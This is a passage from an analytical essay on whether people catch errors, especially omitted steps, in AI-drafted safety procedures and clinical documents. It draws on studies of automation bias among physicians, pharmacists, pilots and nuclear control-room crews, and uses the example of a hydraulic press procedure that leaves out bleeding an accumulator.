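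Nelson and Wright (2026), in *Beyond GPT-4*, objected that the model dated from March 2023 and did both the editing and the checking in a single pass. They also thought the guide was unusually hard to improve because professionals had already edited it. Hospitals' local documents, often written in a hurry, might gain more. This matters because, as Jones notes, local documents are involved in most medication errors related to guidelines. But hospitals that write these documents in a hurry may also have nobody available to check the rewrites.

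### How a text can become easier to read and less safe

Readability formulas count features of words and sentences. SMOG uses the number of words with three or more syllables:

SMOG grade = 3.13 + 1.043 × √(30 × long words ÷ sentences)

Suppose the press procedure read: "Lock the main switch. Open the bleed valve until the accumulator gauge reads zero. Prop the ram. Change the hose." Its only long word is "accumulator", and its SMOG grade is about 6.0. If an editor deletes the second sentence, the grade drops to 3.1. SMOG isn't meant for texts this short, but the same thing happens in long ones. Technical terms tend to be long, and in a safety procedure they often name the hazard.

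Human readers can make the same mistake. The pharmacists often praised GPT-4's pages for being concise, but noted that this sometimes came from leaving information out. Someone who saw only the new page would notice that it was clear, but not that information was missing.

Software that compares the two texts doesn't reliably detect the loss either. Jones gave each rewritten page a BERT score, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The page for amiodarone, a heart drug, had one of the highest scores, 0.95, yet it was one of the four pages where the pharmacists' objections were concentrated. The levetiracetam page scored 0.92 and drew no objections. A wrong unit changes one word among hundreds, so it hardly affects the average. The researchers had told GPT-4 to keep the similarity above 0.9, but it couldn't calculate the score, and three pages ended up below that.

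Revising the text after testing it on nurses made it simpler without this loss. In the earlier work by Jones and colleagues, nurses couldn't find or understand important information in 36 of 340 attempts with the original pages and 3 of 340 with the revised ones. Many of the revisions added material, such as tables and equations for working out doses, but the reading grade still fell. For the antifungal drug voriconazole, the Flesch-Kincaid grade went from 10.5 to 7.9 after user testing, compared with 10.3 after GPT-4's rewrite.

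### Doctors' notes as a human baseline

The most widely quoted human error rate for this kind of work comes from notes that doctors write after consultations. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation*, Moramarco, Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues (2022) had five family doctors listen to 57 mock consultations and mark the errors in five notes on each. Software wrote four of the notes and the consulting doctor wrote the fifth, but the evaluators didn't know that any were human. The human notes averaged 1.3 incorrect statements and 3.9 omissions each.

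Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, tested GPT-4 mainly on recordings from the same set. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each, mostly to try different prompts. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of the sentences in the notes, 1.47% had no support in the transcript, and the notes omitted 3.45% of the transcript's sentences.

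Those two percentages have different denominators, so it is more useful to convert them to errors per note.

| Notes | Incorrect or unsupported statements per note | Omissions per note |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors (Moramarco and colleagues) | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Older summarising software (Moramarco and colleagues) | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| Average of all 18 experiments (Asgari and colleagues) | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 with one of the best prompts (Asgari and colleagues) | 0.1 | 2.2 |

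On these figures, GPT-4 made far fewer false statements than the doctors and about as many omissions, or fewer with a good prompt. Asgari and colleagues call their best results better than human, but they compare only the major errors in GPT-4's notes with all the errors in the doctors' notes. The table counts all errors for both, which makes GPT-4's advantage on omissions smaller.

The two studies also counted errors differently. Moramarco and colleagues found that evaluators agreed only weakly about omissions (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.374), partly because some doctors write down everything and others only the essentials. A senior clinician rechecked two of the human notes and found no errors in one of them, where the evaluators had marked the doctor's reasonable inferences as false.

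Asgari and colleagues directly compared notes that clinicians and GPT-4 wrote from the same kind of transcript, with reviewers marking both under the same rules. The clinicians made slightly more unsupported statements than GPT-4 but fewer omissions. Omissions are the bigger worry in safety procedures, so this result favours human writers. The finding on omissions is more believable because it goes against the interests of the researchers, who all worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes.

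Other comparisons of notes have had mixed results. In a blinded test with 20 young patients, human notes were rated better than ChatGPT-4o's (*Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT-4o in critical clinical dimensions*, 2026). In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, notes that therapists wrote with a model's help scored higher than manual ones on every measure except conciseness.

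Writing a clinical note resembles writing a procedure only when someone gives the model all the facts. A consultation transcript contains nearly everything the note needs, so a reviewer can find omissions by comparing the two. This is a fair test of how well a model might turn a fitter's recorded explanation into a work instruction, but not of how well it drafts from a two-line request that leaves out necessary facts. A note also describes what happened to one patient, whereas a procedure gives instructions for many people to follow.

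### What a fair comparison would look like

The closest thing to a blinded test of human and model procedures is a study of surgical checklists by Caliskan and colleagues, summarised in the blog post *GPT-5 Made Better Surgery Checklists Than Humans* (2026). Two surgeons and an informatics specialist scored 24 checklists for care before and after stomach and bowel operations, 12 written by GPT-5 and 12 by people. GPT-5's checklists covered 97% of the items in the published guidelines, compared with 89% for the human ones. GPT-5's checklists also scored higher for clarity, at 4.8 out of 5 compared with 4.2.

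This is evidence for the supporters' side. But lists scored higher the more fully they copied the guideline, which models do well, and the scoring couldn't detect steps missing from the guideline. GPT-5's lists were also longer and poorly adapted to particular kinds of patient. The researchers advised hospitals to treat them as master lists for local staff to cut down.

Tests in which people carry out the steps are rarer. According to D'Souza and colleagues, earlier work on model-written assembly instructions includes one study that scored the text with automatic metrics and another that used 50 simulated variants of a design. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), blind people followed AI-generated instructions for household products and got fewer than half of the steps right without human help. Pop-up adverts on a web manual made several of them skip or reorder steps, so that result is not a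 reliable measure of the quality of the writing.

A test could settle the matter by having people and models write procedures for the same jobs. Each side would get the same number of human working hours, including time spent prompting the model and correcting its draft. Editors would put all the procedures into one format so that nobody could tell who wrote them. Workers who had never done the job would then follow a randomly assigned version on a training rig, while an observer who knew the machine counted the dangerous gaps and stopped the workers before anything went wrong. The test should also include the procedure already in force, since supporters of model-written procedures want to replace it.

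The hardest part of the test to design is giving every author the same information. If they all get an identical folder of manuals and drawings, the test measures writing skill but removes the advantage that opponents claim for people, which is that they can go and look at the equipment. Researchers would need to run the test twice, once with the folder and once with authors free to gather facts as they normally would. If people did better only in the second test, the remedy would be to send someone to look at the machine before asking a model for a draft.

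Trials like this are feasible. Jones and colleagues used dummy vials and a training arm, and renamed the drug "bathicillin" so that nurses couldn't rely on memory. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent up to three months carrying out a randomly assigned research idea, without knowing whether it came from a model or an expert. *Improving emergency management of status epilepticus* used a randomised simulator trial to compare formats of a guideline for prolonged seizures.

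Jones and colleagues calculated that they needed 121 people per group to detect a fall in serious errors from 30% to 15%. A comparison of model and human authors would also need many different procedures, because one missing step affects everyone who follows that document. With only one document from each, even a study of 273 people couldn't show whether one kind of author writes better procedures or one document just happened to be better.

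## Do the people who approve a draft find its errors?

Somebody has to approve a procedure whether a person or a model drafts it, and the law largely assumes that the approver can find its errors. Experiments with doctors suggest that approvers often can't. In the most relevant one, doctors missed about two thirds of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages. The main experiments used clinical texts rather than procedures, so how far their results apply to a lockout procedure is partly a matter of judgement.

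### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Many patients write to their doctors through an online portal, and some health systems now have a language model draft the replies. Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts in a simulation, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 sites around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited as they saw fit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors.

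Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

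For each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to respond adequately, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Only five flagged the missed ketoacidosis, and one corrected all four drafts.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians, or seven to nine people, sent the faulty drafts unchanged. So for each error, another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in. In a document control system, their edits would look like evidence of a careful review.

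Nineteen of the physicians had just sent at least one reply containing an error, yet 15 agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 18 agreed that they were trustworthy. An approver's confidence in a draft is therefore weak evidence that the draft is sound.

This study was small and included only four errors, and a different four might have given a different result. AI wrote all of the drafts, so the study can't show whether the physicians would have caught more errors in a colleague's drafts.

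### Are omissions harder to find than false statements?

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, points out that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but nothing in a draft points to a leading case that it leaves out. The only way to find the case is to redo the research that the tool was supposed to do. It concludes that reviewing the output can't be enough, even in principle.

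The results from doctors don't show the difference that this argument predicts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, includes a collection of published results on human reviewers. It reports that the physicians in the portal experiment caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. But the experiment had only four errors in all, so one unusually easy or difficult error could have hidden a real difference.

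The physicians also had an advantage that many approvers lack, because the information they needed to find the omission was on the screen. The patient's message described the child's symptoms, and any doctor knows what those symptoms can mean. When the manager approves the hydraulic press procedure, neither the draft nor the request mentions the accumulator.

Three other sets of results show how well reviewers do when they have something to compare the text with. Fox and colleagues cite two of them, from Bedi and colleagues and from Shen and colleagues. The third comes from three pharmacists who compared GPT-4's rewritten medicine pages with the originals. At least one pharmacist flagged an omission in 30 subsections. If all three had flagged one in each of those subsections, there would have been 90 flags, but there were 54.

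| Reviewers | What they checked | Omissions caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians (Biro and colleagues) | Draft replies, with the patient's message | About 25–35% |
| Clinicians (Bedi and colleagues) | A text, with its source document | 50.4% |
| 12 radiologists (Shen and colleagues) | Text with missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone | 61.8% on average, ranging from 42% to 92% |
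| 3 pharmacists (Jones) | Rewritten medicine pages, with the originals | 60% of those that any of them flagged |

The tasks differ too much to compare closely, and most of the higher figures probably overstate how many errors reviewers find. Fox and colleagues call the 50.4% an optimistic upper bound and regard the radiologists' task as easier than noticing that a whole fact is missing. The pharmacists' 60% leaves out any omission that all three overlooked, although some of the flags that only one of them raised may have been too strict. The pharmacists' result is the most relevant to procedures, because nurses use those pages as instructions for preparing injections. Each pharmacist missed a good share of what the others found, even though they had the complete original next to the rewrite and were specifically looking for changes.

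Three audits that Fox and colleagues cite found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in AI-written clinical notes. A reviewer who caught a third of every kind of error would leave those proportions unchanged, so the approved notes would still contain more omissions than false statements.

Fox and colleagues found no published figures on whether people notice an omission when the missing fact also appears somewhere else in the document. Procedures could easily contain such omissions. The press draft might list "hydraulic pressure" among the hazards on its first page but contain no step for releasing it. An approver who remembers seeing it listed might assume the steps deal with it.

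### What faulty advice does to trained doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. An obvious remedy is to teach people about the weaknesses of AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had already completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

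NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a study in which physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received GPT-4o's original recommendations, and the other half received a version in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six. About 70% of the participants in each group consulted the advice.

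Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group given faulty advice also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%. If these averages cover all six cases, as they appear to, and the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the drop in the three cases with faulty advice would be about 28 points.

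The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from believing bad advice. A physician who spotted the error and discarded the recommendation would still have had less help than one in the other group. This distinction matters for approvers because one who rejects a bad draft has done the job, even if no better draft is available.

Qazi and colleagues then designed a second trial to test whether warning cues reduce the problem. According to a copy of its registry entry on the website Syfrah, physicians judge six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and one group also receives two cues: information about the model's general accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The entry doesn't include results.

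Even if such cues help with diagnoses, it is hard to see how they would work for a procedure that omits a step, because software can colour only the doubtful sentences that are in the draft. It could warn the approver about the whole draft, but that would not direct them to the accumulator.

An earlier study of breast X-rays found that wrong advice had a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

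### Polished drafts at a New York hospital

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a summary of the stay. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared AI-written and doctor-written summaries for 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health. Ten residents (doctors in training) had 10 minutes to read a patient's records and 3 minutes to edit the summary. They didn't know which summaries were AI-written. Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited texts.

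The residents changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the doctors' text, and their edits altered the meaning of the AI text about half as much. The senior doctors rated the edited AI summaries as more complete and about equally concise and cohesive, but they found more confabulations (statements the model had made up) in them. Overall quality scores were similar.

Residents may edit a more complete draft less because it needs fewer additions, so lighter editing is weak evidence of poor review. The greater number of confabulations after editing is stronger evidence that the residents let errors through. Small and colleagues' abstract doesn't report how many confabulations the residents removed, so we can't calculate a detection rate to compare with those in the table.

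In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small attributes the problem to automation bias. That doesn't quite fit, because the residents didn't know which texts came from a machine. Some may have guessed, but it seems at least as likely that they trusted polished writing, whoever had produced it. In an invited commentary, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) add that the residents had never met the patients and had little time, both of which may have kept them from noticing subtle errors.

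NYU Langone has since linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from. This should make invented facts easier to catch, but it does little to expose omissions, since a missing fact has no link to follow.

### Tested and untested explanations

Researchers have offered many reasons why people review AI text badly but have tested only some of them. The best-supported finding is that wrong advice makes people more likely to be wrong. A 2017 meta-analysis by Lyell and Coiera found that faulty decision-support systems raised the risk of an incorrect clinical decision by 26%.

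Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but it also led them to abandon estimates they had got right on their own, at a rate of about 7%.

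Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's number when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. The 7% shouldn't be compared with the two thirds of errors that the primary care physicians missed, because it counts only cases in which an expert had already reached the right answer independently. Approvers seldom write their own version of a procedure before reading the draft.

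Pathologists who were more experienced or more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI. Together with the mammogram results, this is fairly good evidence that knowing the subject protects reviewers from relying too much on AI. Neither study could randomly assign experience, so other differences between junior and senior staff may contribute.

Smooth, assured writing plausibly makes people less suspicious, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly. Some informal evidence comes from the How2Everything project, where many of the first annotators missed obvious failures in procedures because the text read well. A proper test would give reviewers the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of one document.

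AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it is usually right. Biro and colleagues suggest that this happened in their experiment, in which 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error, but they couldn't test it because they didn't vary the share of faulty drafts. If this explanation is correct, then as models improve and fewer drafts contain dangerous gaps, approvers will become less likely to find the gaps that remain.

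**Settling on the first plausible answer.** AHRQ also lists confirmation bias, in which people check a text less thoroughly when it agrees with what they already believe, and functional fixedness, in which an obvious solution stops them from considering others. The manager at the metalworking shop thinks of the press as an electrical machine, and the draft gives the steps for isolating one. Both would make the manager less likely to think about oil pressure. But they are general findings from psychology, and the portal experiment didn't measure either.

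The legal argument that missing cases are hard to notice because the reviewer has to imagine them applies here, but the even detection rates in the portal experiment count slightly against it. The difficulty probably depends on what the reviewer already knows. Someone who has serviced accumulators may look for the bleed step without having to imagine it, while someone who hasn't would first have to discover that the press has an accumulator.

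*Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical texts labelled as AI-generated. Labelling a draft as AI-generated might therefore make approvers more critical. That could help if it leads them to check the draft against the actual machine, but a general dislike of AI writing won't help them identify a missing step.

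### Professionals who ignore the draft

Evidence from everyday practice is more reassuring, because the health professionals studied did not approve whatever the software produced. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 health professionals at a large New York health system used only 19.4% of the drafts AI prepared for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in real pilots and that clinicians needed to edit nearly all of the drafts before sending them.

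*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. An automatic classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the assessments from those of doctors who hadn't. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the assessments contained no planted errors, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught one.

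The low use of draft replies may also not generalize to procedures. A doctor who dislikes a draft reply can type another in a couple of minutes, whereas a safety coordinator who rejects a twelve-page procedure may have to spend days writing a new one. The coordinator probably asked for the draft because nobody had those days to spare.

### Would approvers of procedures do better?

People who approve procedures have some advantages over the doctors in these experiments. They are not limited to three minutes. A procedure may stay in force for years, so a firm can justify spending a day checking it, which would make no sense for a message to one patient. The results on experience also suggest that an experienced fitter would find more errors than a newcomer.

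The extra time helps only if approvers use it for checking, and firms often adopt AI to save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a large study of portal messages, which found that errors and superfluous details in AI drafts can leave doctors with more editing to do. Checking a procedure thoroughly might similarly use up most of the time the model saved, which a manager who was promised savings may not welcome. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI-written clinical notes, observes that these tools produce so many notes that it is hard to keep sign-off a real check. Similarly, someone who used to write two procedures a week could now have 40 to approve.

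Several people may also have to sign a procedure, as US drug regulations require for production procedures. An electrician, a hydraulics specialist and a safety officer would each bring different knowledge, and the hydraulics specialist could well ask about stored pressure. Extra signatures help less if the reviewers all tend to miss the same errors, or if each assumes that someone else has checked the difficult part.

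The most important difference is that an approver can go to the press, see the accumulator and find the gap in a few minutes, even without much skill at reviewing documents. An approver who stays at a desk is worse off than the doctors, who had the patient's message to compare with the draft. Most of the detection rates in the table come from people who had a source to compare against, so they may well be too high for a procedure that someone approves without seeing the machine.

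A pilot at Stanford shows that direct knowledge of the subject can help reviewers find errors. *MedAgentBrief*, the tool described in *Physician-Reported Safety Outcomes*, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write hospital summaries overnight, and the physicians responsible for the patients reviewed them over ten weeks in 2025. According to epocrates, the physicians reported made-up content in only 2% of cases but noticed omissions. Some of the missing events had happened after the model wrote the draft, and some laboratory results were stored outside the notes it could read. The physicians could notice these gaps because they knew the patients, but their reports don't include any gaps they overlooked.

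The accumulator is a similar case, since a contractor added it after the manufacturer wrote the manual. A fitter who works on the press every week would probably notice that the draft leaves out the accumulator. But many firms send a draft to whoever has authority to sign it, and that person may never have opened the machine.

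## Do the people who follow a procedure notice that it is wrong?

Once an approver has signed a faulty procedure, the worker who carries it out has the last chance to catch the fault. In simulated emergencies, most experienced nuclear crews recognised when their procedures didn't fit the situation. But those crews had instruments showing that something was wrong, and their members could consult each other. A fitter whose lockout procedure omits a step may be working alone without such instruments, and there is little direct evidence on how often people in that position notice the omission.

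A worker who suspects a fault in a procedure can stop and ask, or adapt the procedure and carry on. Stopping takes less knowledge. An unexplained gauge reading is enough reason for the fitter at the hydraulic press to stop, even without knowing how to bleed an accumulator. To adapt the procedure, the fitter would need to know what the missing step should be.

Some workers evidently notice faults, since 36% of those in Tradesafe's survey said they had seen faulty AI-written safety documents. The survey couldn't count faults that nobody noticed.

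### Which engine to shut down

In 1990, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested whether electronic checklists would reduce pilots' errors. They put 12 two-pilot crews from one large US airline in a simulator and randomly assigned four crews to a paper checklist and four to each of two electronic ones. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991) describes the two electronic designs. With the manual version, a pilot had to acknowledge every item on a touchscreen. The automatic version could sense about 70% of the items and marked those itself once they were completed.

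After a day of training, each crew flew a series of short trips. Just after the last take-off, the simulator imitated a bird strike. A fire warning lit up for nine seconds, and both engines lost power. The right engine was in much worse condition and produced very little thrust. The crew had to decide whether to shut down an engine, and if so, which one.

Segal (1994), in *Effects of Checklist Interface on Non-verbal Crew Communications*, reports that five of the eight crews with electronic checklists shut down the left engine, which was the better one, compared with one of the four crews with paper checklists. All 12 crews landed safely. The crews that left both engines running had discussed more information about the state of the aircraft.

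Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) concluded in *Electronic Checklists* that a checklist can discourage crews from gathering information if it encourages them to rely on its indication of a system's state instead of looking at the system itself. That may be right, but 12 crews are too few to establish it. Even if the type of checklist made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 27% of the time. An experienced pilot who watched from inside the cockpit also gave the crews with the automatic checklist the highest ratings. They averaged 4.3 out of 5 for communication and decision making, while the other two groups averaged about 3.9.

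Other evidence favours electronic checklists. *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, a review by Myers (2016), cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which crews made 46% fewer errors with an electronic checklist than with paper. Boeing sells aircraft with these checklists, but the result is believable because the software tracks skipped items. It doesn't contradict Mosier and colleagues' conclusion, because a good checklist could make people better at completing the steps and less likely to ask whether they are right.

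The NASA experiment varied how the checklist worked, not whether its content was correct, so it is only indirect evidence about faulty documents. Still, something similar could happen with a paper form. A fitter who sees a tick beside "energy isolated" may assume the press is isolated without checking the gauge.

### Nuclear crews with procedures that didn't fit

Control room operators at American nuclear plants must follow detailed written procedures in an emergency. Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested whether following the steps was enough. At each of two plants, up to 11 crews went through two emergencies in a training simulator, giving 38 cases to analyse. In one emergency, reactor coolant leaked into a connected system. In the other, the plant lost the water supply that carries heat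 away from the reactor, and a relief valve also leaked.

The researchers had chosen difficult emergencies, and each one exposed gaps in the procedures.

| Problem with the procedure | What the crews did |
|---|---|
| It told them to find and isolate a leak, but not how | Most looked for it with the help of diagrams and alarm printouts |
| Following the steps did not always lead to the procedure with the relevant guidance | Some realised they were going round in a loop and found another route |
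| It gave no guidance on the leaking relief valve | Most worked out from the symptoms that there was a leak |
| Some steps would have undone a repair they had just made | Most recognised that the steps were wrong for the situation |
| It let them start a safety system early if conditions "degraded" | Most didn't realise they had a choice and waited for a more explicit trigger |

The fourth case is the best evidence that workers can catch a bad instruction. The crews had just restored the water supply when the rules required them to return to an earlier procedure, and some of its steps would have cut the water off again. The procedure writers acknowledged in the background document that this could happen and left it to the operators' judgement.

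The last case went worse. Starting the safety system would have dealt with the effects of the leaking valve but might have delayed the recovery of the water supply. Few crews showed any sign of weighing this benefit against the possible delay. "Degraded" is a vague word, like "adequately" in Bayer's pre-startup checklist, and most crews waited for a clearer instruction.

In every scenario, at least one crew, or roughly 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and responding to it. The figure is probably higher for shop-floor work, because these crews had four or five members, including a supervisor and a technical adviser, and presumably expected trouble while training in a simulator. Most of the gaps also showed up as odd behaviour in the plant, such as a pressure that kept falling, whereas a press with a charged accumulator behaves normally until someone loosens the hose.

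### Blame for following and blame for departing

In *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2003) describes a double bind for workers who follow procedures. They may stick to a procedure that needed adapting, or adapt one and make things worse. After an accident, the employer can blame workers who stuck to the procedure for not thinking, and those who adapted it for breaking the rules.

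Both kinds of failure occurred in the nuclear simulators. In one scenario, most crews let conditions get worse while they waited for an explicit trigger. In another, two crews decided against starting a safety system that the procedure called for, because they thought the plant was only cooling down when in fact the relief valve was leaking. Crews without a leak had made the same decision and been right. Good crews therefore differed from bad ones in whether they understood the state of the plant, not in their willingness to reject a step.

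The dilemma is harder with a procedure drafted by a model. Workers can reasonably trust an old procedure somewhat because it has been used for years, and they may know which colleague wrote it and how well that person knows the machine. They have neither clue with a new draft. Its wording is also likely to be just as confident where the model had no information as where it had good information, so a fitter can't tell from the text which steps to doubt.

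A fitter who stops to ask avoids having to choose between following the procedure and adapting it, but the press stands idle in the meantime, and on a night shift there may be nobody to ask. If a supervisor has complained about the last two stoppages, the fitter has a reason not to cause a third. An employer who treats every question as disobedience will hear about fewer faulty procedures.

### Departures are common, but mostly for other reasons

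Workers in aviation often depart from procedures, even though the rules are strict. This might make a faulty document seem less dangerous. In a study published by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, observers recorded 899 deviations on 60 airline flights, an average of 15 per flight, with a range of 1 to 38. Of these deviations, 194 involved the use of checklists.

Many of these deviations were mistakes, not corrections. On one flight, the written procedure was right, but the first officer forgot to set the pressurisation system, perhaps out of habit, because most of the airline's Boeing 737s didn't need that action. Two later checklists each included a check of the same panel, and the pilots missed the wrong setting both times.

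People also depart from procedures on purpose. James Reason's chapter *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-based Behaviour* describes violations as usually deliberate but not malicious. *Bending The Rules* (Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, 2016) lists the main reasons: workers expect to have to bend the rules to get the job done, feel able and experienced enough to manage without following every step, see a shortcut or a better way, or have to improvise because of poor planning.

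That list does not include finding an error in the procedure, although some of the people who expect to bend the rules may expect to because they have worked from bad documents. A high rate of departures is therefore poor evidence that workers are catching errors. Someone who skips the tag on the disconnect to save time is no more likely to bleed the accumulator. The airline figures also don't show how often maintenance workers depart from their instructions. They could well do so more often than airline crews, since fitters usually work with less supervision and less standard equipment.

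### The fitter who knows the press

Suppose a hose on the press starts leaking during a production run, when the accumulator is fully charged. A fitter who has looked after the press for ten years opens and locks the disconnect, then bleeds the accumulator and props the ram, all without looking at the procedure, so its omission of the last two steps does no harm.

But this fitter hasn't necessarily noticed that the procedure is wrong. People who know a job well may not read the document at all, or may fill in missing steps from habit as they read. Even a fitter who notices the fault has little to gain from reporting it, because the job goes fine either way. Experienced workers' habits protect them but hide the fault from everyone else, so an employer benefits much less from these habits than from a report of the fault.

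Memory is also less dependable than it seems. *Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items*, a study of how well airline pilots recall emergency steps, cites earlier research showing that people make more errors of recall under stress, such as leaving out steps, adding steps or getting the order wrong. The pilots in the study made mistakes even when they were calm and had a poster of the flight deck in front of them. Mosier and colleagues concluded that asking crews to perform steps from memory can also discourage them from gathering information, much as an automatic checklist can.

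Pilots rarely use emergency steps, so these are harder to remember than routine ones. A fitter who bleeds the accumulator every month should therefore remember that step more easily, but could still forget the bleed valve if interrupted after locking the disconnect. Reading a correct procedure would then remind the fitter, but reading this one would confirm the fitter's belief that it was time to start work.

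### The fitter who doesn't

Now suppose the hose fails at two in the morning, and the only person available is a contractor who has never seen the press. The contractor follows the procedure carefully, including the start-button test. The accumulator's gauge still shows pressure, but the procedure doesn't mention the gauge, and the test probably makes the contractor less likely to look around.

A new employee on the day shift would be in much the same position, but with more people nearby. Segal points out that pilots who sit side by side learn a lot from watching each other's hands, and may notice when a colleague fails to do something expected. An experienced fitter standing at the press could similarly ask why nobody had opened the bleed valve, but the contractor works alone at night.

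The contractor may still be an expert. Someone who services hydraulic machines for a living could recognise the accumulator and know what it does. General knowledge of the trade can make up for not knowing a particular machine if the hazard is visible and of a familiar type. It would help less with a mislabelled valve or a second accumulator behind a panel.

The procedure therefore works least well for the people who depend on it most, and following it carefully doesn't protect them. In this example, a careless contractor who wandered round the press before starting would be more likely to see the gauge than one who followed the procedure carefully.

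### When the training comes from the same document

A worker can catch a missing step if they learned it from a source other than the procedure, such as a fitter who shows newcomers how to make the press safe. If the employer writes the training slides and quiz from an approved procedure that omits the accumulator, the training will omit it too. New staff could then score full marks without knowing that the press stores energy, and they will have more reason to trust the procedure because it matches what they learned.

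The effect was similar at Longford, where the operators' training had the same gap as their procedures, though the training may not have come from the procedures.

Using a model to turn a procedure into a course makes this easier to do by accident, because the procedure is the obvious file to attach. The loss would also be gradual, because the older fitters know about the bleed valve and the employer may see no change until they retire. This argument is plausible but untested. A researcher could test it fairly easily by training one group from a document with a missing step and another with an experienced worker, then giving both groups the faulty document at a safe training rig.

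### Would a label help?

An employer could label a procedure "drafted by AI" in the hope that workers would read it more critically. There seems to be no study of such labels on workplace procedures. The nearest evidence is Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on people who used a computer aid after being warned that it could be wrong.

Eighty students carried out simulated flying tasks, which included watching gauges and responding when a reading went out of range. Half had an aid that alerted them to events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events or give bad instructions, but that the gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. On average, these students followed 3.92 of the six instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

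The results for missing prompts are more relevant to procedures that omit a step. The aid gave no alert for six other events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. Having an aid that usually told them what to do seems to have made students much worse at noticing what it left out.

The students had taken in the warning. They estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still made errors by following it. The experiment can't show that warnings are useless, because every student with the aid received one and might have done even worse without it. The students also had only seconds to respond, whereas a fitter can take a few minutes to look over the press. The aid was useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for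 those without it.

A "Drafted by AI" label could also do harm. It might give a confident worker an excuse to ignore the correct steps as well as the faulty ones, and if an employer used models for most of its documents, the label would soon be on most of them. It also doesn't show the reader what to do differently. "Nobody has checked this procedure at the press" would be more useful because it gives the contractor a reason to inspect the machine before starting work, though nobody has tested either wording.

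## How does one error multiply between the draft and daily use?

An approver reviews a procedure once, but workers may follow it hundreds of times, so an error the approver misses affects all of those jobs. On average, a shared error needn't do more harm than workers' separate slips. It is less likely to hurt anyone at all, but if a procedure contains one, it will probably hurt more than one person unless somebody corrects the document.

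### A simple model

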